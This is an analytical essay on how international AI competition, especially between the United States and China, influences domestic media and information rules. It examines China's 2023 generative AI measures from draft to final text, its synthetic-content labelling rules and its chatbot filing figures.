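# How International AI Competition Shapes Domestic Media and Information Policy

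## How rivalry over AI can reach rules on speech and media

States competing over artificial intelligence (AI) try to have more capable systems than their rivals, put them to use sooner, and control the chips and technical standards behind them. Most accounts of this competition deal with trade, investment and military power, but it also affects matters that look purely domestic, such as what a chatbot may tell its users, which foreign apps people may install, and whether a company may train a model on newspaper articles without paying the newspaper. Governments that want to add or drop rules in these areas can cite a rival abroad as a reason.

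### Who competes, and for what

The United States and China are the two leading competitors in AI, and their industries are structured differently. Gul (2026) writes in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that three American companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) compete at the frontier, the highest level of general capability at a given time, and that American labs mostly keep their models proprietary. In China, dozens of companies build competitive models, and many release them as open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. According to Gul, the countries' goals also differ, with the Americans making long-shot attempts at artificial general intelligence and China caring more about practical uses and spreading the technology through its economy.

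The size of the American lead over China in AI depends on how it is measured. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports that Stanford University's annual survey put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, although private investment in the United States was 23 times as large ($285.9 billion against $12.4 billion). *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% for June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous twelve months. Both measures show a shrinking American lead, so an American politician can say with some truth either that the country leads or that it is about to lose the lead.

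*How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War* (Bradford, Li and Waxman, 2025), a study of advanced chips, summarizes the usual account of what the governments want. The United States wants to keep its edge by denying China key components and knowledge, chiefly through export controls. China sees this as an attempt to contain it and responds by trying to become self-sufficient. The European Union wants to avoid being harmed by the rivalry between the other two. It has some leverage through its very large market, whose rules foreign companies must follow to sell there, and through the Dutch company ASML, which makes the world's most advanced chip-printing machines.

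*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 44 American and Chinese government and company documents collected in April 2024, and finds at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk it tracks except privacy. Donald Trump's second administration has since rescinded the main American document, President Biden's executive order on AI. If the two sides share many concerns and one of them still drops a safeguard, disagreement about the danger is probably not the whole reason.

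### What counts as information policy

Information policy governs what people and companies may publish, generate, recommend, label or use as training material, and who may own the channels. The Chinese examples come from a 2025 history of Chinese AI policy by the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank.

- Publishing: a social media company deletes a user's post because the law forbids its content.
- Generating: a chatbot in China avoids a question about Tiananmen. Teams from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main regulator of online content, audit how models respond to politically sensitive questions.
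- Recommending: someone scrolling through a Chinese app switches off the algorithm that picks the next video. Platforms added such switches after CAC rules of March 2022.
- Labelling: a synthetic picture carries a visible "AI-generated" notice, which Chinese rules adopted in March 2025 require from that September.
- Training: a publisher discovers that an AI company has copied its archive to train a model, and the law determines whether the company needed permission.
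- Owning: a short-video app keeps its name and its users but gets new American owners, because Congress would not let the Chinese parent company keep it.

Information controls are narrower, covering state measures that block, require or steer particular content, including censorship of AI outputs. A ban on discussing Tiananmen is an information control, but a rule that a picture must be labelled is not, because it leaves the picture unchanged. Ownership rules are harder to classify. The American law on TikTok, the video app then owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, concerned the app's ownership and banned no opinion. Yet The Guardian's *The US Supreme Court’s TikTok Ruling is a Scandal* (2025), an opinion article, argues that its main effect was to give the US government enormous power over the policies of a speech platform. On that view, an ownership rule can work as an information control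 without mentioning content.

### Bradford's three models

For some years the usual way to compare American, Chinese and European digital regulation was a scheme by Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University. *After the Fall of the American Digital Empire*, a 2023 essay drawn from her book *Digital Empires*, describes the American approach as market-driven because it protects free speech and the incentive to innovate, and leaves government a small role. Bradford called the Chinese approach state-driven because it combines the pursuit of technological dominance with Communist Party control over what citizens say to each other. She called the European approach rights-driven because it weighs free speech against other rights such as privacy and dignity. In her account each power also exported its model, the Americans through their companies, the Chinese through the networks they built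 abroad, and the Europeans through rules that other countries copied.

The scheme now fits some policies better than others. An April 2026 article in Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, lists American restrictions on TikTok and on transfers of personal data to foreign adversaries, and describes them as going well beyond European ones in some respects. Europe has meanwhile moved slightly away from the type the scheme assigns it. The part of its AI Act that covers high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it, as Perugini describes in *Europe's regulatory double bind*.

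Huq (2025), in *The Geopolitics of Digital Regulation*, had already doubted that Bradford's types fit what governments do, since a government must adjust its rules to powerful companies at home and rival states abroad at the same time. Wenlong Li, cited in the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*, had also objected that the labels leave out how complicated each system is and how much it changes. Bradford's types are still a fair description of where the three systems started, but a poor guide to which way a government will move when its rival gains ground.

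### Five routes from rivalry to domestic rules

The most familiar route is loosening rules so that domestic firms can keep up. The case for doing so is the race argument, that stricter rules at home would give a rival state the lead in AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects American examples. Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off. In the same speech, he warned of authoritarian regimes using AI for propaganda and surveillance. OpenAI told the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030. Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws said that without it the United States would lose to China. Abiri calls giving up safety rules because of this belief the "Regulation Sacrifice". Party circles in China have a similar saying, quoted by the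 Carnegie Endowment, that the greatest threat to security is a failure to develop.

Rivalry can also produce new restrictions on the rival's apps and models. In April 2024 Congress gave ByteDance 270 days to sell TikTok or face a ban. Huq observes that Congress singled out TikTok, among many apps that collect and sell personal data, because its owner was Chinese. Chander (2026), in *The National Security Internet*, describes such measures as part of a wider change. China pioneered national firewalls to keep out foreign information, and governments in many countries now build barriers to stop their citizens' data from leaving. A government can add restrictions like these and loosen other rules in the same year because of the same rival.

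A third possibility is that rivalry influences political standards for what models say, though this link is harder to establish. China's wish to steer content predates the chatbot race, since its 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms told platforms to promote "positive energy" and socialist values some months before ChatGPT appeared. Competition may still affect how strictly a government enforces such standards, because a state that fears falling behind has a reason to regulate its developers lightly. It may also give officials an argument for adopting them, if they come to believe that models spread a country's values to users at home and abroad.

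Governments sometimes press each other directly, and Abiri notes that the Trump administration has pressed allies to join it in deregulating. Resistance to such pressure may lead to new policy. Burwell and Propp (2026), in *Digital sovereignty*, found that American hostility to European technology rules had so far accelerated the EU's effort to depend less on both Silicon Valley and China. Advocates on the American side also invoke China. Caro (2026), in *Europe’s digital agenda is a gift to China*, objects that the EU's Digital Markets Act burdens the very companies that keep the West ahead. Bradford (2025), by contrast, urged Europe not to abandon its lead in regulation out of "appeasement or misplaced fear". These are different motives, since a government may drop the same rule either to placate an ally or to catch up with a competitor.

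The last route is industrial policy, in which a state builds up a chosen industry through funds, procurement, infrastructure or trade measures. China's AI+ initiative, which the Carnegie Endowment likens to a rallying cry more than a plan, encourages the whole economy to adopt AI. Local governments and state-owned companies have hurried to install models from DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model reached the frontier in early 2025, and Liaoning Province is aiming for an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027. Such policies affect speech rules indirectly. A state that pays for a system, or buys it for its hospitals and offices, gets a say in how the system behaves, and officials who have promised growth from AI have a reason to oppose strict regulation of it.

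### How to tell influence from a convenient justification

A politician who cites China may be responding to China, or may have wanted the rule all along and found a good argument for it. The two motives can be hard to separate, as in a small case from outside AI that Jia (2024) describes in *American Law in the New Global Conflict*. The US State Department used to bar some employees from working on particular countries because of their personal ties there. In 2009 an association of Asian-American diplomats began to complain that this was discriminatory, but it won only modest procedural changes. As tension with China rose, the number of restrictions grew, and reformers began to argue instead that the department needed these people's languages and knowledge in order to compete. In March 2023 the Secretary of State announced that the department would issue no more such restrictions.

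Jia attributes the security language partly to the reformers' tactics and also thinks it appealed to officials. For the study of policy, whether an argument changed the outcome matters more than whether the speaker believed it. Another explanation for the reform is that it required little sacrifice from the administration and fitted its wish to differ from its predecessor.

Timing is the easiest evidence to check. If officials were already preparing a rule before the rivalry intensified, the rivalry did not originate it, though it may have sped it up. Timing is a poor guide when several things happen at once. Chinese regulation of AI eased after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but China was also in a severe economic slump, which would have been reason enough to regulate a growing industry less strictly.

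Comparing a rule's draft with its final text gives finer evidence of which clauses changed and which stayed, because only a few months separate the two and much else stays the same. The CAC published a very strict draft on generative AI in April 2023 and a softer final version, the Interim Measures, in July. In between, scholars held roundtables and proposed amendments, and companies, above all Baidu, quietly lobbied for similar ones. A firm that would save money under a lighter rule has a motive to talk about foreign competitors whether or not they threaten it. Its claim may still be true, but it needs support from someone with less to gain.

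Governments also give reasons in official records such as recitals, committee reports and court filings. These show what officials were prepared to defend in public, which may not include all their motives. Even in a democracy, the record is not always open. The Intercept (2025) pointed out that the details of the TikTok threat that Congress discussed remain classified, so outsiders cannot assess the main reason for the law.

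A rule may have changed for reasons that would have applied without any rival, and the TikTok law has attracted several such explanations. *Old Scripts, New Platforms*, a 2026 law review essay, connects the law with a much older American suspicion of Asians. Jia recounts that when a federal court examined an earlier attempt to ban TikTok in 2020, the court noted that the government had not considered having the American company Oracle host all US user data. If a narrower measure would have dealt with the danger, the danger alone does not explain the ban. More generally, Bradford and colleagues trace much of each power's strategy to its constitution and its relations with business, and *Techno-Federalism* (2025) adds the interaction of central government, local government and markets.

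The best test of whether fear of falling behind keeps rules light is whether a country tightens them once it feels secure. The Carnegie Endowment finds roughly this pattern in China since 2017: loose rules while the country was catching up, a crackdown from 2020 when it felt strong, and looser rules again after ChatGPT. But the economy rose and fell in step with technological confidence, so either could have been the cause. The two diverged in early 2025, when DeepSeek restored confidence while venture capital funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half year on year. The period since then is therefore a better test than any earlier one.

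Evidence from China is still more circumstantial than evidence from the United States or Europe, because officials deliberate in private and outsiders have to infer their motives. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning ministry, signed the Interim Measures second, right after the CAC, and the Carnegie Endowment takes this as a sign that growth had become more important relative to control. The rise in generative AI services filed with the CAC, from 64 in 2023 to 238 in 2024, is more ambiguous. It could mean that the regulator trusted its controls more, or simply that more companies had something to file. The same history also gives a reason for the easing that is unrelated to the United States: a chatbot talks to one person at a time, so a forbidden answer does the Party less harm than a post that millions share.

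## China's 2023 rules for generative AI, from draft to final text

On 11 April 2023, just over four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the CAC published draft rules for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, sound, video or code. The final version, the Interim Measures, came out on 13 July and took effect on 15 August. Both texts are public, so readers can compare them to see which demands the government dropped.

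### What changed between April and July

Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) translated the draft as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, holds an English version of the final text, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The two texts differ greatly in substance, but small differences in wording mean little because different translators produced them.

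| Subject | April draft | July final text |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of outputs | Generated content must be "true and accurate" | Providers take effective measures to increase accuracy and reliability |
| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers take effective measures to improve it in these respects |
| Forbidden outputs | Filter them, and retrain the model within three months so that they do not recur | Stop and remove them promptly, correct the model and report to the authorities; no deadline |
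| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan in serious cases that other laws do not cover | None beyond those in other laws; suspension of the service remains |
| Scope | Research, development and use of generative AI products, and services to the public | Services to the public; research and internal use are exempt |
| Security assessment and filing | Every service, before it opens to the public | Services that can influence public opinion or mobilize people |
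| Profiling of users | Banned | No ban |
| Overreliance and addiction | Providers must protect all users | Providers must protect minors |

Chinese AI experts had called for major revisions to the accuracy clauses. Under the draft, a company whose chatbot invented a court case would have broken the rules however hard it had tried to prevent this. Under the final text, it has to show that it took effective measures. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, explains that companies probably could not have met the original standard. Language models learn from text and images scraped from millions of websites, no company can check all that material for truth, and nobody had found a way to stop the models from making things up.

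The draft's three-month deadline for retraining models would have been possible to meet but expensive. According to The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation*, companies would have had to retrain models outside their normal schedule, including old ones still in use, and developers of open-source models would have had the most trouble. The final text treats retraining as one remedy among several. It also adds a requirement that providers report any illegal content they find to the authorities.

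The state lost little by dropping the fines. Bloomberg's *China Unveils Final Version of Generative AI Rules* (2023) puts the maximum fine at about $14,000, a trivial sum for Baidu or Alibaba, and under both versions the regulator first applies the penalties in existing laws such as the Cybersecurity Law. The draft also allowed the regulator to end a service, while the final text mentions only suspension.

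How much the scope narrowed depends on how one reads the draft. The usual English translation covers research and development as well as public services. *Unveiling China’s Generative AI Regulation*, by Sun and Zeng, calls this misleading and reads the Chinese as applying the whole article only where a company served the public. If that reading is right, the exemption in the final text confirmed a limit that already existed. The confirmation was still valuable because the draft left "the public" undefined, so a firm that licensed a model for its own staff could not tell whether the rules applied to it. Sun and Zeng’s *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* reports that an expert opinion later posted on the CAC's own WeChat account supported internal use and the supply of models from one business to another.

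The draft required a security assessment, in effect a license, for every generative AI service offered to the public. The final text requires one only for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a category that plausibly includes any general chatbot but may leave out, say, a tool that cleans up product photographs. *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, 2024) describes China as the only country at the time that required companies to obtain this kind of approval before launching a generative AI service. Other clauses in the final text leave room for more licensing later, since providers must obtain any permit that another law requires, and separate rules apply to news, publishing, film and the arts.

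The last two changes in the table have received less comment, but they also bear on whether the government became less cautious. The draft banned companies from building profiles of users from what they typed. The final text omits this ban, and Sun and Zeng infer that companies have more freedom to profile users. The government also narrowed the duty to prevent overreliance and addiction to cover only minors. It weakened both protections for users even though they were technically possible to meet and had little to do with censorship.

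### What stayed

Both versions invoke the "core socialist values", the Party's official list of civic and national virtues, and both forbid content that incites subversion of the state, separatism, terrorism or ethnic hatred. The final list of banned content is about as long as the draft's. It omits content that may disrupt the economic or social order, but adds content that endangers national security and interests, undermines social stability or harms the nation's image. It also applies to users of generative AI services, whereas the draft's list addressed the companies that provide them.

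The published draft applied the socialist values clause to generated content. Its article on training data required legality, respect for intellectual property, consent for personal information, and truth. The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times, instead reports that the draft required training data itself to comply with the information controls and reflect socialist values. According to the article, this would have set Chinese companies back by months, because early Chinese models were built on open models such as Meta's Llama that had been trained on Reddit and Wikipedia. Companies may well have feared that officials would read "legality" broadly, but the draft contained no explicit demand for ideologically pure training data that the government could later drop. The final text kept the rule that training data must come from lawful sources.

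The state also kept control over foreign services. By February 2023, according to Zhang, Chinese authorities had told Tencent and Ant Group to keep ChatGPT off their platforms. The Interim Measures then explicitly empowered the CAC to have other agencies block foreign services that break Chinese rules. At home, Chinese chatbot companies therefore faced censorship duties but little direct competition from OpenAI.

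### How filing and security assessment work

The registration procedure predates the chatbots. It comes from China's 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms, which created an algorithm registry, a government database of algorithms that can influence public opinion or mobilize people. According to Sheehan, developers submit information on how they trained and use the algorithm, including the datasets, along with a security assessment report. A shortened version of the filing becomes public once the registration succeeds. Some companies had to make more than five filings for a single app, one for each algorithm in it. In early meetings, CAC officials understood so little of the technology that company representatives used metaphors to explain it.

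Lawyers whom Zhang cites found that the assessment for generative AI required more detail and more time than those for ordinary online services. The Interim Measures do not specify its questions or pass mark. Those details came later in technical standards, mainly the Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Services, drawn up by TC260, a standards committee associated with the CAC. The Carnegie Endowment considers these standards highly burdensome, but they made it clearer to developers how to comply.

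In practice, models must pass a test. *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (Sheehan, 2026) describes tests of thousands of questions on sensitive topics, from "incitement to subvert state power" to age discrimination. The model must answer at least 90% of them "correctly", and companies must screen their training data in a similar way. The 90% pass mark is a concession, because the draft would have made every false sentence a violation. The provider must still remove and report any illegal output it finds after launch.

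The biggest companies won approval quickly. Within two weeks of the rules taking effect, the CAC had approved chatbots from eight companies, including Baidu and SenseTime, as Zhang (2023) notes in *Chinese Regulators Give AI Firms a Helping Hand*. By 4 September the number was eleven, though Sun and Zeng note that some of these companies may have filed voluntarily. Sheehan reports that other companies waited several months for an answer, and that some gave up generative AI for industrial applications after seeing the requirements. Apple, on official orders, removed about a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store around the time the rules took effect. Compliance has remained a burden. When the start-up Zhipu AI prepared to list its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, it warned investors about the cost of complying with half a dozen or more AI regulations and said it could not be sure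 that regulators would always find it compliant.

### How the text came to change

The CAC finished its previous regulation, on "deep synthesis" (the Chinese term for synthetic media), on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT appeared. Its wording already covered most generative AI, but officials had written it with deepfakes in mind, and its main requirement, labeling, does little to control a chatbot's political answers. The CAC therefore started on new rules, and its first draft emphasized control, as its earlier rules had.

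Critics had until 10 May to comment on the draft. Seven Chinese scholars proposed limiting security assessments to services that could actually sway public opinion, and the final text does so. Industry representatives and lawyers asked how anyone could guarantee the truth of data taken from the open internet, and the final text dropped the guarantee. Both changes match published objections, which is good evidence that the criticism influenced the rules, although officials may have reached the same conclusions themselves.

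The evidence for company lobbying is weaker than many accounts suggest. The Carnegie Endowment's source for Baidu's lobbying is a newspaper article from 16 March, before the draft existed, so it can show only that Baidu had launched its Ernie Bot. There is other evidence of industry influence. Sun and Zeng list Baidu, Xiaomi, SenseTime, YITU, Megvii and CloudWalk among those whose views appear to have shaped the revision, and Bloomberg describes months of consultation between government and industry. Alice Zhu, a lawyer who has represented Alibaba, told The New York Times that some influential technology companies had succeeded in changing policies at the draft stage, though she was speaking of Chinese rules in general. Companies almost certainly influenced the text, but outsiders cannot tell which companies were responsible for which changes.

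*Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) shows that outsiders had also shaped both of the CAC's earlier AI rules. Technology companies persuaded regulators to write "deep synthesis" instead of the more alarming "deepfakes", and a magazine article about exploited food-delivery workers led to new protections for people whose schedules an algorithm sets. Outside pressure in the delivery-worker case added duties for companies, while in 2023 it mostly removed them.

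The planning ministry, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), is listed second among the signatories, after the CAC. New signatures in July were routine, because the CAC had also issued its earlier drafts alone and then brought in other ministries for the final versions. But the NDRC's presence was unusual, since it had signed neither of the earlier rules. Its place in the list is weaker evidence than its presence, because the ministries after the CAC appear in the usual order of the State Council, China's cabinet. The science ministry was also new to the CAC's binding AI rules, and The China Project regards it as a counterweight to an agency whose only mandate was security and information control. The signatures show that ministries responsible for growth had a say, though not who wrote which clause.

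The schedule limited the time for bargaining. According to Sun and Zeng, the CAC approved the final text internally on 23 May, thirteen days after comments closed and seven weeks before publication. Unless other ministries changed the text after that, the CAC made its concessions within six weeks of publishing the draft.

### Zhang's account of strategic leniency

Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor then at the University of Hong Kong, has made the fullest case that the leniency was deliberate. She argues that the Interim Measures offered the Chinese public little protection, and that their main effect was to show investors, local officials and companies that Beijing wanted the industry to grow. Most observers, by contrast, saw the measures as a restriction on Chinese companies.

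The argument rests on what the legal scholar Richard McAdams called the expressive power of law. A law can change behavior without punishing anyone, because people learn from it what the authorities want and can use it to coordinate. Zhang thinks this matters more in China than elsewhere. Chinese officials and judges answer to their superiors and follow policy where the law is vague. Ministries often send conflicting signals, so a regulation that several of them have agreed on is more believable than a speech. The government also uses laws to mobilize the bureaucracy for campaigns.

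Her example of how an omission can convey information comes from the internet industry. For two decades, Chinese technology companies had raised money abroad through offshore structures that arguably violated the spirit of China's limits on foreign investment. A 2015 draft law would have tightened control of these structures. The final law of 2019 left those clauses out, and investors took the omission as permission. The removal of clauses from the generative AI rules between April and July 2023 could have sent a similar signal. So could three articles in the final text that expand on the draft's brief support for innovation. One promises "tolerant and cautious" regulation, and others encourage companies to share computing resources and the state to open up public data.

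Zhang also explains that the Chinese government has little commitment to regulating AI companies strictly because it invests in them, supplies them with data and buys their products. She expected this leniency to give Chinese firms a short-term advantage over Western ones. In her 2023 article, she contrasts the Chinese rules with European privacy law, under which Italy had temporarily halted OpenAI's operations, and with the private lawsuits facing American companies. She does not recommend the Chinese approach, which she thinks leaves citizens unprotected and could let dangers build up until officials notice them too late.

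Gilad Abiri, who coined the term "Regulation Sacrifice", reached nearly the opposite conclusion with Yue Huang in *A Red Flag*, a 2023 law journal note. They see the Interim Measures as a deliberate decision to slow down generative AI, mainly for internal political reasons, and welcome it as a chance to avoid an international race to the bottom. Their reading fits the parts of the draft that the government kept and the months that some companies had to wait, but it fits the revision badly, because the government softened a draft that would already have slowed the technology down.

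Zhang's account has its own difficulty in the comparison with the United States. American companies faced lawsuits, but no law required them to put thousands of political questions to a model before releasing it. Scott Singer, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, told The New York Times that the testing the law requires of OpenAI before launch is "quite different" from what it requires of Alibaba. The Interim Measures left Chinese firms much better off than the April draft would have, but it is doubtful that they gave those firms an advantage over OpenAI. Chinese companies later closed much of the gap, but Sheehan credits this mostly to researchers, engineering resources and computing power, and partly to rules that regulators could adjust as they learned.

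### Rivalry, the economy, or rules nobody could follow

Zhang herself names the weak economy and American chip controls among the reasons for the leniency, so the disagreement is about how much of it each one explains.

The evidence for an economic motive is strong. Growth fell to 3.1% in 2022, according to the Carnegie Endowment, and property investment dropped by 10%. The government was also easing regulation outside AI, for instance on sending data abroad, which fear of ChatGPT alone would not explain. The exemption for business use fits this motive well. MERICS's *China’s censors back down on generative AI*, an August 2023 article from a German think tank that studies China, links the exemption to Xi Jinping's wish to use AI in the "real economy", in areas such as drug discovery, manufacturing and rail freight. Youth unemployment is often cited too, but it is weaker evidence because it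 reached its record of 21.3% in June, after the CAC had already approved its revision.

Technical impossibility explains the changes to the accuracy clauses well and the change to the deadline partly, but little else. Companies could have paid the fines, avoided profiling their users and submitted every public service for assessment. The CAC also keeps some rules that companies cannot follow precisely. Platforms, for example, still have a duty to spread "positive energy", which is too vague to enforce consistently. Such a rule can be useful to a regulator, which can accuse almost anyone of breaking it.

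It is harder to isolate the effect of fears about the chip controls, which in late 2022 looked like a possible threat to the survival of Chinese AI but later proved milder. MERICS argues that the controls helped to make this one of the first AI rules that the CAC had to write under intense geopolitical competition, and that the result was among the most heavily amended regulations in its history. The text gives this some support. The final version added chips to the technologies whose independent development it encourages, and sharing computing power makes sense for a country that expects to run short of it. But the draft had already urged companies to prefer "secure and reliable" software and computing, so this worry did not begin between April and July. Because the chip controls are part of the rivalry with the United States, they also support the view that competition influenced the rules,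 though with the motive of avoiding defeat rather than seeking an advantage.

Before April, ChatGPT was already out, the economy was weak, the chip controls were in force and language models produced false information, yet the CAC still wrote a very strict draft. These conditions alone therefore cannot explain the revision. It most likely came from the consultation, in which scholars, companies and the growth ministries pressed concerns that a censorship agency had given little weight. Rivalry made those concerns harder to dismiss. Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School, quoted by the AFP reporter Jing Xuan Teng in August 2023, wrote cautiously that the shift "might be viewed" as a sign that Beijing believed in an AI race. The Interim Measures themselves call for international cooperation and a Chinese part in writing international rules, but they mention no rival.

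The exemption for research is the best evidence that competition mattered, since it helps companies build better models whether or not they have anything to sell. The economic slump alone could explain the exemption for business use. Neither exemption covered public chatbots, the products most like ChatGPT. For these, the government relaxed the requirements for truthful content, the retraining deadline and some protections for users, but kept the political limits on content and its right to inspect services before launch. Its priorities have changed little since. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, written after China's main AI conference, found that Chinese regulators were still concerned primarily with information security and politically sensitive content, ahead of catastrophic misuse or loss of human control.

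## China's content controls after DeepSeek

The Carnegie Endowment argued in July 2025 that Beijing tightens its control over AI when it feels technologically strong and loosens it when it feels behind. If so, stricter rules should have followed DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025. The government has since begun to enforce labels on synthetic content and has regulated companion chatbots, so outsiders can now check the prediction against these measures.

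### Four periods since 2017

The Carnegie Endowment divides Chinese AI policy into four periods.

| Period | How leaders saw Chinese AI | Signature policy | Economic figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Go-Go Era", 2017 to early 2020 | Still catching up | New Generation AI Development Plan (2017) | Growth of about 6.5% a year; 48% of the world's equity funding for AI start-ups in 2017 |
| "Crackdown Era", 2020 to late 2022 | Level with the United States, or ahead in places | Rules on recommendation algorithms and on deep synthesis | Growth of 2.3% in 2020 and 8.4% in 2021 |
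| "Catch-Up Era", late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind again after ChatGPT | Interim Measures (2023) | Growth of 3.1% in 2022 and 5.4% in 2023 |
| "Crossroads Era", since early 2025 | At the frontier | Labelling rules (2025) | Venture capital for AI start-ups down almost 50% in a year |

Until 2020 the science ministry led AI policy, and the CAC played only a marginal role. The 2017 plan set a goal of world leadership in AI by 2030, and provinces competed for companies with subsidies and research parks. By 2020 Chinese firms such as SenseTime dominated the global facial recognition market, and many in the Party believed that China had caught up. The CAC then became the main regulator of AI, while the government fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and stopped Ant Group's share sale at the last minute. The release of ChatGPT ended this confidence, and the government postponed its plans for a comprehensive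 AI law.

According to the Carnegie Endowment, early 2025 was the first time since 2017 that Beijing's confidence and China's economic growth diverged. Before then, a government that felt strong and had a booming economy could risk strict rules, while one that felt behind in a slump could not. After R1, confidence was high, but the trade war with the United States threatened to weaken the economy further. Growth slowed from 5.4% in the first quarter of 2025 to 4.5% in the fourth, according to the National Bureau of Statistics' official annual report, *中华人民共和国2025年国民经济和社会发展统计公报* (2026). The rules should therefore have become stricter after R1 if confidence matters more to Beijing than growth, and looser if growth matters more.

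The Carnegie Endowment's figures fit the pattern less well. Between 2017 and 2020 the economy grew steadily while leaders still thought China was behind, and the rules stayed light. This looks like an earlier case of the two factors conflicting, and it suggests that confidence matters more, although there was also much less AI to regulate. The crackdown also began in 2020, when growth was lower than in 2022, the year of the slump that supposedly forced Beijing to relent. Officials in 2020 could blame the pandemic and expect a recovery, so the low growth may have worried them less.

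Some of the early restrictions after R1's release applied to DeepSeek itself. Officials in Zhejiang, its home province, reportedly screened investors who wanted to meet its managers and told headhunters not to approach its staff. Some employees reportedly gave up their passports because they might know state secrets, and leading AI researchers were told to avoid traveling to the United States. These measures were meant to keep the United States from acquiring Chinese talent and knowledge, so rivalry explains them better than it explains any content rule of the period.

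### How the labels work

The labelling rules consist of CAC measures and a mandatory technical standard, GB 45438-2025, both in force since 1 September 2025. As the law blog Inside Privacy (2025) explains, they require two kinds of label. Explicit labels are ones people can notice, such as the words "AI-generated" on a picture. Implicit labels are embedded in the file's metadata and can record where the file came from. Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* gives the definitions in English.

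Labelling duties apply at each stage from generation to viewing. The company that runs the model must add both labels. If it lets users download or export the result, the file must also include the visible label, as the law firm Loeb & Loeb (2025) notes. App stores must ask developers whether their apps generate content and check their labelling material. People who post synthetic content must declare it. Social media platforms must read the metadata of uploads and tell viewers when the tag identifies a file as synthetic. If there is no tag but the user has declared the content, the platform marks it as possibly synthetic. If only the platform's own detection finds traces of AI, it marks the content as suspected synthetic.

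Companies visibly complied with the labeling rules. Zhipu AI's chatbot, for example, now displays an "AI-generated" notice and adds a disclaimer to any text a user copies from it, Caixin Global (2025) reports. The rules also forbid tampering with labels. In February 2026 the authorities began cracking down on false information spread without AI labels, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree.

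### Whether rivalry explains the labels

The Carnegie Endowment counts the labelling rules among the early signs of tighter control after DeepSeek, but most of what they require is older. The CAC's deep synthesis rules, finished before ChatGPT appeared, already required labels on synthetic media. In August 2023 the standards committee, TC260, adopted a guide to visible and hidden marks for text, images, audio and video, which the law firm Morrison Foerster summarizes. The CAC published a draft of the labelling measures in September 2024, four months before DeepSeek released R1. Officials therefore began the measures for other reasons, though confidence after R1 may have encouraged them to finish.

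Chinese regulators had domestic reasons to require labels on AI-generated content. During the National Day holiday in October 2024, people shared videos in which a cloned voice of Lei Jun, the head of the electronics company Xiaomi, complained about traffic jams and swore at people. The videos drew more than 120 million views. Geopolitechs' *China‘s new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content* describes this incident and a synthetic picture that people mistook for a photograph of a real disaster. In 2025, Lei raised the misuse of cloned faces and voices at the National People's Congress, China's legislature.

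Other governments have imposed similar labeling duties. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to mark synthetic output in machine-readable form and requires those who publish deepfakes to disclose them. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the European Commission issued draft guidelines on these duties around July 2026. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies to tell users when generative AI has produced content. India amended its internet rules in February 2026 to require visible labels and embedded metadata. Large platforms must also ask users whether an upload is synthetic and then check the answer.

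India's labeling system is close to China's, though India is a democracy and a much smaller competitor in AI. All four governments faced the same convincing, easily made fakes, which is enough to explain why each wanted labels. China enforced its detailed rules before the other three, but it had also been working on labels for longer. The authorities may differ in how they use the labels. A tag that records a file's source could help a censor find out who made it, and officials can act on a missing label without having to prove what is true.

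### Why a private answer may worry censors less

The Lei Jun videos show why the Party fears content that spreads. One post can reach millions of people who can see that many others have watched it too, which worries a government concerned about collective action. An objectionable chatbot answer reaches only one user, and the next user may get a different answer. The Carnegie Endowment offers this difference as one possible reason why China slightly eased its AI rules in the two years before mid-2025.

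The argument has limits, because users can post screenshots of answers and a model's bias will recur across millions of separate conversations. The CAC therefore still tests models on political questions before launch. But a regulator can approve many more services if it tolerates occasional slips.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has approved many generative AI services. National filings rose from 238 in 2024 to 446 in 2025, bringing the total to 748, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The total had reached 1,245 by 31 October 2026, according to the CAC's latest notice of filed services, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The average rose from about 37 filings a month in 2025 to about 50 a month in 2026. Another 955 apps and features run on a model that has already been filed, so they need only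 a simpler registration with the local branch of the CAC.

These figures count only successes, so they do not show how many companies the CAC turned away or how long the others waited. Still, if the CAC had used its renewed confidence to restrict entry, the monthly figures would probably have fallen.

### The rules for human-like chat services

On 27 December 2025 the CAC published a draft on "anthropomorphic" AI, meaning services that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with their users. It mainly addressed harm to users, such as addiction or suicide. Such harm is harder to regulate because chatbot conversations are private.

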